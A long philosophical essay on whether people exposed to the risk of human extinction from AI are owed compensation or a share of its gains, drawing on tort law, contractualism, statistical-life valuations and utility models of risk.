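The family living downwind of a weapons test is in a situation closer to hers. They didn't agree to the test, and perhaps nobody warned them. The government owes compensation if one of the children develops cancer from the fallout, and there may be a case for paying the family even if nobody falls ill. Hayenhjelm imagines a society in which everyone has agreed that nuclear power is worth the danger, but some people have to live next to the plant. Paying those people evens out the burden, whether or not the plant ever leaks. A family downwind could ask for the same treatment, but not for much of a share of the gains, because a weapons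 test produces little that anyone could divide.

AI reverses this pattern, because everyone faces roughly the same danger of extinction but a few people could end up with nearly all the gains. Evening things out would then mean spreading the gains. This supports the girl's claim to a share even if she lost nothing and her life contributed nothing to the venture. But Hayenhjelm's example assumes that everyone agreed, and neither the downwind family nor the girl did. Without that agreement, payment can make the result fairer but can't justify having imposed the risk.

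### Which debt fits the AI transition

Compensation suits people who never agreed to the risk, but it is limited to what they lost, regardless of how many stars there are to share. If exposure to a danger that passed is not a loss, the girl is owed no compensation. An independent right to a share of the gains would be worth more the more stars there are, but it is hardest to defend for someone whose property nobody used.

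The best model for this compensation is the price people could have charged if somebody had asked their permission first. This isn't quite hazard pay, because there was no agreement. It explains why the girl might deserve more than her loss, and why the gains matter, because backers would pay more for permission if their venture could earn more. They would probably also have to pay with part of the proceeds, since no company has enough money to buy everyone's permission in advance.

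The size of the girl's compensation depends on how much power she has in the imagined negotiation. An employer can look for the workers who will accept the lowest premium, but a company that risks extinction exposes everyone, including people who would demand far more. If it needed permission from every one of 8.2 billion people, and none of them had a bargaining advantage, a natural result would be for each to get the minimum they would accept plus an equal share of what remained. The girl and the company's founders would each get close to the 120 million stars of an equal division. But with that many vetoes, somebody would surely refuse any offer, and then there would be no AI transition and nothing to share.

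If any individual could veto any risk, no aeroplane could fly, because each one might crash into somebody's house. If a majority could accept the risk on behalf of everyone, the company would need to persuade only about half the world, and the price could be far lower, perhaps a comfortable income or a few stars. So the idea of a missing price can support a share of cosmic resources, but it supports a very large share only if each person should have had something close to a veto.

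## Whether a danger that never came about is a loss

The girl in Azerbaijan can collect a payment only if she survives the AI transition. But then she will be healthy and perhaps much richer, and it is hard to say what loss the payment would compensate.

Most dangers harm some people and leave others unharmed, so they don't raise this puzzle. If fumes from a factory kill ten of the thousand people living around it, the families of the ten can claim for their deaths, and few people worry about what the factory's owner owes the other 990. But extinction would kill everyone, so if it doesn't happen, everyone is in the position of the 990. Premise 3 of the argument, that people exposed to the risk have a claim to something even if no harm follows, has to hold in that case.

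### The chance of safety as something to lose

Perhaps the survivors did lose something. Claire Finkelstein, a legal philosopher, argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have an interest in their chances of staying safe, so anyone who lowers those chances harms them, whatever happens later. Some courts do something similar in medical cases, as Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry explain in *Negligence Without Harm* (2022). If a doctor's carelessness reduces a patient's chance of recovery, these courts multiply the lost chance by the damages for the whole injury. If those damages would be $1 million and the doctor cut the chance of recovery from 40% to 10%, the patient gets $300,000. By the same method, the girl's loss from a 5% risk of extinction is 5% of the value of her life.

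However, the patients in such cases usually did get worse, and the girl is fine. Vincent, in *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk*, thinks there is a deeper difference too. In Vincent's example, a room has four doors, with hungry lions behind three and safety behind the fourth. At first, one of the lions' doors is locked. Vincent compares the careless doctor to someone who locks the safe door, which ensures that anyone who leaves will meet a lion, and a person who exposes others to danger to someone who unlocks the last lion's door, which only worsens the odds. The survivors of the AI transition would be like people who left through the safe door.

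This doesn't fit every patient, since one whose chance falls from 40% to 10% still has some chance left. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, see no real difference between losing a chance and gaining a risk. If somebody burns a man's lottery ticket, the man has lost a chance of the jackpot, or equally has run a risk of missing it. That loss is permanent. Suppose instead that somebody takes the ticket without asking, stakes it in a card game, wins, and puts it back before the draw. The owner's chance of the jackpot falls during the game, then returns to exactly what it was. The girl's chance of survival also falls during the transition and recovers when the danger ends.

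Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, thinks that people put at risk lose freedom. A free person needs a range of options, and a risk can take some of them away, much as a trap closes a path. He doesn't think every risk does this, since a trap in a remote forest takes no options from someone who spends her life in a city. The risk from AI is different because the girl faces it whichever option she chooses, so for a while she has no safe options.

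A review of Oberdiek's paper on the law website Jotwell (2013) raises the same difficulty about time. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at somebody who is eating dinner and hasn't noticed him. He pulls the trigger and the gun doesn't fire. Afterwards, the diner has all the options he had before. One could reply that the diner was less free for a moment, and that for the girl the moment might last years. But she would have spent those years in the same way without the danger, and it is hard to argue that losing a freedom matters much if she never noticed it was missing.

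The legal philosopher Stephen Perry doubts that risk can be a harm at all. As Handfield and Pisciotta explain, he separates two meanings of probability. One is how strongly the evidence supports something, and this can't be a harm. If everyone has good reason to think a gun is loaded but it is empty, the person in front of it was never in danger. The other is how often something actually happens in cases of the same kind, which depends on the cases we count. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers fires one time in six, but it never fires if we count only the times when the bullet was in another chamber. So whether there was a risk depends on how finely we can sort the cases, and therefore on how much we know. A harm such as a broken leg doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Finkelstein and Oberdiek both take a harm to be a setback to someone's legitimate interests, and Thomas Rowe argues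 in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* that risk isn't such a setback.

Stephen Perry's objection is especially hard to answer in the case of AI. There will be only one AI transition, so nobody can measure how often such transitions kill everyone, and estimates like the 5% median among AI researchers can only describe the evidence. Suppose somebody proves in 2050 that the first superintelligence was never going to hurt anyone. If a risk has to be a fact about the world to be a harm, people who had lived under the apparent risk would then learn that it had not harmed them.

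### Wronging people without harming them

Even if that proof turned up, the companies would still have risked her life, given what they knew at the time. Handfield and Pisciotta answer the objection in roughly this way. They accept that risk isn't a harm but think that imposing it can be a wrong, because people judge conduct by the evidence available when somebody acted. A man who drives through a red light with his eyes shut wrongs the people on the crossing, even if none of them was in his way.

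Handfield and Pisciotta defend a theory by the philosopher David McCarthy. He thinks everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, and that anyone who infringes this right must normally compensate the person put at risk. McCarthy allows more than one form of compensation. Someone who imposes a one-in-ten risk of losing $100 can pay $10 at once or guarantee to pay $100 if the loss happens. Either leaves the other person's prospects as good as they were before. With the guarantee, which works just like ordinary negligence law, a careless driver doesn't have to pay every pedestrian he passes.

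The guarantee fails for some dangers. Suppose scientists at a hospital accidentally expose a visitor to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of getting an incurable cancer. If they wait and she falls ill, no sum is likely to make up for dying. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest paying her straight away, with an amount that would have persuaded her to accept the risk beforehand. Extinction is a more extreme case, because a guarantee to pay the girl if she dies would be worth nothing. On McCarthy's theory, that leaves direct payment, which she can claim whether or not the danger comes about.

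The girl can also claim payment for the risk after the danger has passed. An insurer that covers a warehouse for a year keeps its premium if there is no fire, because it would have borne the loss if there had been one. The girl would likewise have borne a loss if the AI companies' gamble had failed. If they should have paid her for that risk beforehand, they still owe her the payment after the gamble succeeds.

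Not everyone accepts that such a wrong gives the victim a claim to money. Vincent argues that carelessness may be a reason to punish the careless person without showing that anyone else has suffered something that needs compensation. The legal scholar Glen Robinson, whose proposal Vincent criticises, would let people sue over toxic exposures before they fall ill, but would award nothing once the danger is known to have passed. Under Robinson's rule, the girl might have a claim today and lose it once she was known to be safe.

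Robinson aims to deter carelessness. *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases* (Rosenberg 1996) similarly holds that deterrence is the strongest, and perhaps the only, justification for claims based on risk. But a fine would deter AI companies just as well, so deterrence is a poor reason to give the money to the girl in particular.

McCarthy's right may also forbid too much. Cycling to work and cooking in a block of flats both put other people at some risk, so a right against all risk would seem to rule out ordinary life. Sune Holm calls this the problem of paralysis in a 2016 paper on rights against risk. One way round it is to let people carry on as before if they pay compensation. But nobody could work out what they owed for every trip to the shops, and a guarantee to pay for injuries would not help the rare person who dies.

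It seems more workable to say that very small risks infringe no right, or that people who impose similar risks on one another owe each other nothing. Either rule would let people cycle and cook, but would not excuse the AI companies if the risk of extinction is anywhere near 1%, because that is not a small risk of death and the girl imposes no comparable risk on them.

### What courts and governments pay for

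In most courts, the girl would have no case. According to Adar and Perry, English and American law usually gives nobody a right to sue over negligence that caused no actual damage. Harm is also a key element of liability in France and Germany. Michael Buckley, an American railway pipe fitter, was exposed to asbestos for three years through his employer's negligence. He had no symptoms when he sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected both claims.

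Adar and Perry would abolish the requirement of harm. They argue that a person breaches a duty as soon as they act carelessly, whatever happens next, and that people can already sue over trespass or false imprisonment without having lost anything. Courts could then order a careless company to take precautions, award its potential victims a token sum, punish it for outrageous conduct, or make it hand over what it gained.

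Even this reform would probably do little for the girl. Adar and Perry rule out compensatory damages where there has been no harm. When a danger affects very large numbers of people, they suggest courts might allow only an order to stop or a single punitive award, because separate payments to everyone would be too expensive to administer. Making the company hand over its gains is more promising for her, since that doesn't require a loss. But the sum would normally be what the company saved by skipping precautions, although Adar and Perry accept that it could in theory be more.

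Scheuerman (2012), whom Adar and Perry cite, argues that liability for risk is redundant because having to pay for actual injuries already gives people enough reason to be careful. That may be true of drivers, but the prospect of paying for injuries can't give a company enough reason to avoid an accident that would leave nobody to sue it.

British judges came close to treating risk as damage in Barker v Corus, a 2006 House of Lords case. Barker had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working with asbestos for two employers and later for himself. Nobody could tell which exposure was responsible. The judges held that each employer should pay only in proportion to its share of the risk, which is almost exactly one of the rules McCarthy proposes. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that creating a risk was the damage each employer had done. Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma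 within months, so a victim could again recover the full sum from any one responsible employer. But even under the original ruling, workers who had been exposed to asbestos and stayed well could claim nothing. The size of the risk only determined how much each employer owed a worker who had the disease.

A scheme in the United States sounds more encouraging. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, let it lapse in 2024, and revived and extended it in July 2025. The government now pays $100,000 each to eligible people who lived downwind of nuclear tests, took part in the tests, or worked in the uranium industry. People who lived near certain sites holding waste from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, can get $50,000, or their medical costs if those are higher. If these residents have died, their families can get $25,000.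 Claims are due by the end of 2027.

The US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act doesn't pay people for exposure alone. People who lived downwind of the nuclear tests generally need to have spent at least a year in an affected area during the testing period and to have developed a disease on an official list, most of which are cancers. They don't have to prove that radiation caused the disease. Some of them would have fallen ill anyway, so the government is in effect paying those people for having been at risk. But their healthy neighbours, who lived under the same fallout, get nothing. After a successful AI transition, everyone would be in the same position as those neighbours, having faced a danger that didn't harm them.

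### A farmer under the flight path

Laws can be mistaken about what people deserve, and a more basic test is whether everyone affected could accept the rules. According to contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so slight benefits to millions of people can't together outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about how to weigh objections when outcomes are uncertain. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) shows that this disagreement affects who should be compensated.

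He imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being severely injured by falling aircraft debris in their lifetime. Ex ante contractualists judge air travel before anyone knows who will be injured, if anyone, so they discount each person's objection to a severe injury by its one-in-a-million chance. A ban would certainly deprive passengers of the benefits of flying, so they permit air travel. Ex post contractualists judge it by the outcome they should expect. The chance that debris will injure at least one of the ten million is about 99.995%, so someone will almost certainly have an undiscounted objection to a severe injury. That person can reject air travel unless the rules provide enough compensation.

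One of the victims is Jeb, an Amish farmer, who loses his left arm while tilling his field. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate him. The airlines could promise $500,000 to anyone the debris hits, or they could give everyone under the flight paths 50 cents now and nothing later. Both offers have the same expected value, so ex ante contractualists have no reason to insist on the first, and they would have to prefer the second if it paid a dollar instead. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has just lost his arm that he has already received his dollar. He concludes that compensation should go to the people who actually suffer the harm, as ex post contractualism requires.

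Extinction reverses the advantage, because it would leave no one like Jeb, lying injured in a field while other people flew off on holiday. Only those who escaped could be paid, and paying them for the risk would be callous to no one. On the ex ante view, the girl can object to a 5% chance of death, which is 50,000 times as high as Jeb's chance of injury. A payment would improve her prospects beforehand, even though she would receive it only if she survived. So if the companies can afford one, she can reject any rule that lets them go ahead without it. Ex ante contractualism therefore supports premise 3, but the payment would be part of what makes the risk acceptable and wouldn't imply that anyone had wronged her.

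On the ex post view, a person who survives the risk unharmed seems to have no claim. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if the chance that at least one person will suffer it is close to 100%. Debris from aeroplanes hits people separately, so the chance that it hits someone rises with the number of people living under the flight paths. But a 5% chance that everyone dies together is only a 5% chance that anyone does, however many people there are. Most likely nobody dies, and the survivors have no harm to claim for. Ex post contractualism would then be stricter about ten injuries from aeroplanes than about a 5% risk of extinction, which amounts to 410 million expected deaths.

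That is very hard to believe, and Endörfer isn't committed to it. His paper is about routine activities, and he notes that when no particular harm is foreseeable, ex post contractualists may also discount harms by how unlikely they are. That would bring them close to the ex ante view and to granting the girl some payment. But if extinction were almost certain, they would have no use for payment. Endörfer thinks nothing can compensate for death, so his view would forbid the transition unless stopping it would lead to even more deaths. He makes the same exception for ambulances, which may speed through traffic if they save more people than they kill.

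### Fear and changed plans

Even if risk itself is not a harm, some survivors will have suffered real losses. Adar and Perry point out that people who know about a danger may live in fear, spend money on precautions or give up things they wanted to do. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may lie awake, decide not to have children, or stop saving for retirement and reach 70 without a pension.

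People's fear of extinction would probably justify only modest compensation. Endörfer thinks a small extra payment could cover people's fear of becoming an uncompensated victim like Jeb. He has tiny risks in mind, and a 5% chance of extinction is far more frightening, so suppose everyone alive were owed $10,000 for their fear. The total would be $82 trillion, or about 1.4% of one year's output in the $6 quadrillion economy that Bostrom and colleagues imagine, so it could be paid without giving anyone a claim to other galaxies.

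Changed plans could justify a larger claim. The worker's missing pension is easy to measure, but the couple who gave up having children may have lost something that no ordinary sum could replace. Most people with such claims would have followed the debate about AI closely, including some who work at AI companies and worry about what they are building. The girl in Azerbaijan has never heard of AI, so she didn't worry about it or change her plans. If anyone owes her anything, it must be for the risk itself.

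## How large a payment bearing the risk could justify

If somebody owes the girl in Azerbaijan something for the risk itself, we still need to work out how much. According to Premise 4, her claim grows with both the risk and the gains of the venture that created it. Economists have priced risks of death for decades, so their figures are a natural place to start.

### Multiplying by the value of a life

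The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current official figure, which analysts use to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost.

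Applied to a 10% risk of extinction, the sum is short:

- 10% × $14.2 million = $1.42 million for each person.
- $1.42 million × 8.2 billion people ≈ $11.6 quadrillion.

The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so the payment comes to almost a century of world output, but only about two years' output of the far richer economy that Bostrom and colleagues imagine.

One could object to using an American figure for everybody, since poorer people have less money and so pay less for safety. The American figure is roughly 160 times US output per person. If everyone's figure were the same multiple of their own country's output per person, the total payment would fall to about 16 years of world output, but the girl would then get far less than an American for the same danger.

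Both totals depend on multiplying a large risk by a price for tiny risks, which doesn't work. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, considers a person with $60,000 whose value of a statistical life is $10 million. She would pay about $990 to lower her risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, close to the $1,000 that multiplication gives. For removing a risk of 1 in 100, multiplication gives $100,000, which is more than she has. In the standard economic model she would pay a little over $48,000, and Hammitt finds even that implausible.

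Someone who has to be paid to accept a danger faces no such limit. Frankel and Linke (1991), in *The Value of Life and Hedonic Damages*, imagine 1,000 workers who each accept an extra $2,000 a year for a job that kills one of them annually. Together they put a price of $2 million on one death among them. That doesn't mean any of them would sell his own life for $2 million, and most people wouldn't sell theirs for any sum. As a risk approaches certainty, the payment people demand must at some point start rising faster than the risk. At 10%, then, multiplication overstates what people could pay to escape the danger and understates what they would need to be paid to accept it.

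Broome (1978) argues in *Trying to Value a Life* that even the prices people accept for small risks depend on ignorance. In one of his examples, a computer has listed the people a government project will kill, and the list is sealed in a box. While the box stays shut, everyone will accept a modest sum for the small chance that their own name is inside. If somebody opened it, the people named would refuse any sum. Broome therefore accuses governments that rely on such prices of taking unfair advantage of people's ignorance.

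With extinction, either everyone dies or no one does. No payment would be enough if everyone dies, and none would be necessary if no one does, so a moderate price for the risk makes sense only before the outcome is known. But the companies also have to decide before it is known, so it is reasonable to ask what they should have offered then.

### What a survivor would need

A better method is to ask how well the survivors would have to live for the gamble to leave people no worse off on average. This requires a utility function, which turns a person's yearly consumption into a number for how good her life is. Economists often use the logarithm, which makes every doubling of consumption add the same amount of utility.

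Let *c* be a person's current consumption and *c*₀ the level at which life is barely worth living, and assign death a value of zero. Suppose the transition carries a one-off risk *p* of death and survivors consume *c*′ from then on.

- Without the transition, her utility is ln(*c*/*c*₀).
- With it, her expected utility is (1 − *p*) × ln(*c*′/*c*₀), because she gets nothing if she dies.
- Setting these equal and rearranging gives *c*′/*c* = (*c*/*c*₀)^(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

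Someone who consumes 100 times the bare minimum would need about 5% more consumption to compensate for a 1% risk, and 67% more for a 10% risk. At a 50% risk she would need 100 times her current consumption, and at 90% she would need 10^18 times.

An equal share of the reachable stars is far more than most of these amounts. The Sun gives off about 10^23 times as much power as one person uses. If consumption rises in proportion to energy, a share of 100 million suns would multiply a person's consumption by about 10^31. By the formula, that increase would exactly compensate her for a risk of about 94%. Even a single sun would compensate her for a 92% risk.

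This is because extra suns add very little utility on a logarithmic scale. With 100 million of them, her life would have about 16.5 times its current utility, so she would break even on a gamble that gave her one chance in 16.5 of getting them and killed her otherwise. If the risk was really 10%, almost all of that share would be overpayment. The formula gives only the least she would accept, and anything more would depend on her bargaining power.

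Exact compensation wouldn't divide the stars equally, either. For a 10% risk, a villager who consumes 10 times the minimum needs 29% more than she has, while a company founder who consumes 1,000 times the minimum needs 115% more. In absolute terms, the founder is owed nearly 400 times as much. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) finds the same pattern in its models of economic growth and extinction risk: people with little have more to gain from higher consumption, so they are more willing to risk their lives for it. Most people who want the girl to have a share of the stars would dislike a rule that gives the founder hundreds of times as much as the villager for the same risk.

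### When no payment is enough

The logarithm has no upper limit, so enough consumption can make up for any risk short of certain death. But extra consumption may lose its value faster than the logarithm implies. One example is the function *u* = 1 − *c*₀/*c*, which is zero at the minimum consumption *c*₀ and approaches 1 without reaching it. Someone at 100 times the minimum already has a utility of 0.99. If her risk of death is 1%, only infinite consumption would bring her expected utility back to 0.99, and at any higher risk no amount would.

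That 1% ceiling depends heavily on her starting consumption. Under the bounded function, a person who consumes 100 times the minimum values a year of life at 99 years' consumption. Jones puts the actual figure for an average American at about six years' consumption, because estimates of the value of a statistical life imply that a year is worth around $250,000 to someone who consumes about $40,000. To match this under the bounded function, her starting consumption has to be seven times the minimum, which raises the ceiling to one in seven, or about 14%. Under the logarithmic function, it has to be about 400 times the minimum.

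The table gives the consumption that a survivor would need, as a multiple of what she has now.

| Risk | Logarithmic, starting at 100 times the minimum | Logarithmic, matched to Americans' choices | Bounded, starting at 100 times the minimum | Bounded, matched to Americans' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.06 | Impossible | 1.06 |
| 5% | 1.27 | 1.37 | Impossible | 1.46 |
| 10% | 1.67 | 1.95 | Impossible | 3 |
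| 50% | 100 | 400 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 90% | 10^18 | 3 × 10^23 | Impossible | Impossible |

The two matched columns agree at 1% because both fit how people respond to small risks. They differ by half at 10%, and at 50% one gives a large payment while the other gives none. Evidence from wages and car safety can't show which is right, since hardly anyone trades money against a 50% chance of dying.

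On either function, though, only a narrow range of risks would justify a payment the size of a galaxy. On the matched bounded function, a millionfold rise in consumption exactly compensates for the risk only if the risk is within about one in eight million of the ceiling. If the value of extra consumption falls more slowly than on the logarithmic function, large payments are rarer still. For example, if utility rises with the square root of consumption, a person at 100 times the minimum would need only 21% more consumption to compensate for a 10% risk, and about 83 times as much for a 90% risk. Compensation for the risk of extinction is therefore usually either modest or impossible.

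Jones's results depend on the same choice of utility function. He asks how much risk a society should accept for the sake of growth. This is the same calculation in reverse, because a gamble is only just worth taking when the gains exactly make up for the danger. In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. With logarithmic utility, the best plan is to use AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With the matched bounded function, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best plan with either function is never to start.

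In Jones's second model, the danger comes all at once, and AI can give the survivors infinite consumption. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking, a result he finds unappealing. With the bounded function, the highest risk worth taking is 7.1%. This is half of the 14% ceiling, because people in the model would have grown richer without AI and so have less to gain from it. With a function that levels off faster, the limit is 2.6%. The limit is much higher if AI also lengthens people's lives, since longer life makes up for a risk of death more directly than consumption can.

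All these calculations treat extinction as only a personal risk of death. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) suggests that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths, because people who die in the ordinary way can leave children behind. That would justify a larger payment. Suppose the girl cares about everyone else's survival as much as her own, and starts at 100 times the minimum with logarithmic utility. A 10% risk would then justify 2.8 times her present consumption instead of 1.67 times. She would have to care about humanity's survival about 140 times as much as her own for 100 million suns to be the right payment. Some people may care that much, but it would be strange to compensate them with a private fortune.

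When no payment is enough, governments might do more good by spending the money on reducing the danger. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate that Americans have on average about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. They argue that the interests of people now alive alone justify much more spending on prevention. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, ran ten million simulations with risks from AI of up to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little.

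### A share of an insurance payout

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that the girl is claiming a share of the gains. If so, it doesn't matter how much would compensate her for the risk, just as it doesn't matter how little an investor would have settled for. English courts have awarded a share of a venture's gains to people who never agreed to take part in it.

In *Foskett v McKeown*, decided by the House of Lords in 2000, some 220 people had paid about £2.6 million for plots of land in the Algarve. The money was supposed to stay in trust until they got their plots. Nobody developed the land, and most of the money disappeared. Timothy Murphy, one of the men behind the scheme, had a £1 million life insurance policy with a premium of £10,220 a year. He paid the first two premiums himself and used £20,440 of the buyers' money for the fourth and fifth. The source of the third was in dispute.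 Murphy killed himself in 1991, and the insurers paid out £1,000,580.

His children argued that the buyers should get back at most £20,440 with interest. The buyers replied that their money had paid at least two of the five premiums, so they owned at least 40% of the payout, or about £400,000. The Court of Appeal sided with the children on the main point and gave the buyers only their premiums and interest. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed this by three votes to two and gave the buyers a proportionate share.

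The buyers therefore stood to receive about 20 times what Murphy had taken from them, though their money had apparently not affected the payout. *Foskett v McKeown*, a case note in the *Melbourne University Law Review*, explains that the policy had an investment element that would have kept it going, so the insurers would have paid the same amount without the last two premiums. The two dissenting judges thought this was decisive. They compared Murphy to a trustee who spends trust money on his own house without raising its value, and has to return only what he spent.

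This seems promising for the girl. Her exposure did nothing to help an AI company succeed, but that is no longer an obvious objection if the buyers could share in gains that their money did nothing to produce.

But the majority could ignore that question only because the buyers owned the money. In Lord Browne-Wilkinson's words, it was "a case of hard-nosed property rights". Murphy had used the buyers' money to pay the premium, so they owned part of the policy from that day, and when it paid out £1 million they owned part of that. Lord Millett added that ownership can't depend on how events turn out. The buyers would have had the same right if the policy had been perfectly safe, so the judges weren't rewarding them for having run a risk.

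The girl has nothing comparable to trace. If a shield had protected her, and only her, from the AI transition, the company would still have built the same system with the same chips and reached the same stars. Her exposure to the risk was a by-product of the company's work. Her life was in danger, but it wasn't used to make spacecraft or acquire galaxies, and she still has it afterwards. She may have contributed in other ways, for instance by writing something that a language model learned from, but that would give her a claim even if the transition had been perfectly safe.

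The company arguably took something more important than money, because it used her safety without asking, and it would be odd for the law to protect savings better than lives. But the law usually protects lives by forbidding people to endanger them and punishing those who do, without making the victims part-owners of what the offender gains. Suppose a man speeds through a crowded town to place a bet before a race starts, and wins £1 million. Had he driven safely, he would have arrived too late. The danger to the pedestrians was a means to his winnings, and a court might be right to take those winnings away from him, but few people would think that each pedestrian owned a part of them.

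People who take on a risk by agreement don't automatically get a share either. If a woman guarantees her friend's $100,000 business loan, she bears part of the risk, and the bank might not have lent the money without her. If the chance of default is 10%, a fair fee would be around $10,000. Even if the business later makes $50 million, she doesn't own part of it unless she asked for shares in return for the guarantee. So even if the girl's exposure was an input, it might earn only a fee that depends on the size of the risk.

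### What proportion the risk would earn

If exposure earns a share, someone has to decide how large that share is. This was fairly easy in *Foskett*, because everyone who paid into the policy had paid in pounds, but the three judges in the majority still disagreed about the method. Two divided the payout according to the premiums, while Lord Millett preferred to count the investment units that each premium had bought. Investors in AI contribute dollars and the girl risks her life, so their contributions have no common unit.

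The value of a statistical life could determine the size of the payment. Suppose investors put $10 trillion into AI and the risk of extinction is 10%. The risk to people's lives would then count as a contribution of $11.6 quadrillion and entitle them to 99.9% of the gains. With a 1% risk they would own 99.1%, so making the transition ten times safer would hardly change their share.

With a risk of one in a billion, the lives would count for only $116 million, about a thousandth of 1% of the total. But that share of 10^18 stars is still around 1,400 stars for every person alive, which is absurd for so small a risk. The method also relies on the same multiplication that fails for large risks.

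Another way to set the proportion is by how much of the gains the companies owe to having taken the risk. Suppose a company could have built the same AI safely by waiting ten years, so that taking the risk saved it ten years. The expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable stars out of range each year. A ten-year delay would therefore have lost about two billion of the 10^18 stars, or a quarter of a star for each person alive. But if there was never going to be a safe way to build it, the whole cosmic future depended on taking the risk, and this method would attribute all 10^18 stars to it. A company's rivals and its critics will disagree about which case is nearer the truth, and the girl's share would be 500 million times larger in the second than in the first.

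An equal division among everyone exposed avoids this arithmetic. It would give the girl her 120 million stars whether the danger had been 1% or 50%. Her share would grow with the gains, as premise 4 requires, but no longer with the risk.

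## Whether survivors are already paid by the benefits of AI

If the AI transition goes well, doctors may be able to cure most diseases, goods may become very cheap, and the girl in Azerbaijan may live for centuries. The companies that put her in danger could then say that they have already compensated her. Compensation only has to leave her as well off as she would have been if nobody had built superintelligence, and she would be far better off than that. On this view, nobody owes her anything more, so the danger she faced gives her no claim to a galaxy.

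### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks AI development is more like risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics sometimes make. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously, so forgoing AI isn't safe either. Bostrom helped propose paying the girl, but he doesn't discuss in this paper how this argument affects her claim.

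His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average if it is never launched. He also assumes that if people survive the launch, medicine will keep their yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

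The break-even risk changes a good deal with the assumptions. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a few of them. Discounting by 3% means valuing each year of life 3% less than the one before.

| Life after a successful launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| 60 years, each twice as good as a year now | 67% |
| 60 years, no better than now | 33% |

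Even the lowest figure is above most estimates of extinction risk. Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people, and he warns that the models don't by themselves support any policy.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, makes a similar comparison in lives. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die during the wait. At today's death rate the number is closer to 600 million, but that is still over seven times the 82 million expected deaths from one percentage point of extinction risk. Barnett also argues that any AI capable of killing everyone would be capable of curing ageing. That may be true, but the cure might still not reach a village in Azerbaijan.

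Both ask how fast people should build superintelligence, and Bostrom expressly leaves aside who will get the profits. But the same arithmetic shows how easily a good outcome could compensate for the danger. Someone with 40 years left who faces a 10% risk of immediate death loses 4 years on average. She can be compensated only if she survives, so she needs about 4.4 extra years, because a 90% chance of 44.4 years averages 40 years. This is the earlier calculation of what a survivor would need, with years of life in place of consumption. If survivors get 1,400 years, they receive about 300 times the extra years they need.

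Not everyone wants the extra years of life that AI might bring. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that the planner in Bostrom's analogy decides when to operate by adding up years of life, without asking the patient. People may care more about their children's happiness, or about living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this way of deciding all things considered, and that he was working out one part of a more complicated view. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that they wouldn't accept even 1%.

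This is a serious objection to launching without asking anyone. It is weaker support for the claim that survivors would still be worse off, because someone with no wish to live to 1,000 may be very glad of another five healthy years, or of a cure for her son's leukaemia. On Bostrom's comparison, then, most people who receive the new medicine have no remaining loss to compensate.

### Compared with what

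Bostrom's simplest model compares an operation with no operation, but a patient can also compare her operation with a more careful one. Suppose a surgeon skips some checks to catch a flight, raising his patient's risk of dying in surgery from 3% to 10%, and she wakes up cured. He has saved her life, but a careful operation would very probably have saved it too, so he can't count the cure as compensation for the extra danger.

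Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for a slower, safer launch. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% today and safety research halves it every year. By his formula, the best time to launch is in about 19 months, when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. Waiting that long gives people an average of 1,302 more years, compared with 1,260 if AI is launched at once. Launching at once therefore shortens each person's expected life by 42 years, which is more than she had left without AI. To make up for this loss, survivors would need a life expectancy of 1,447 years instead of 1,400. The new medicine doesn't provide those extra 47 years, because the later launch would have brought the same medicine.

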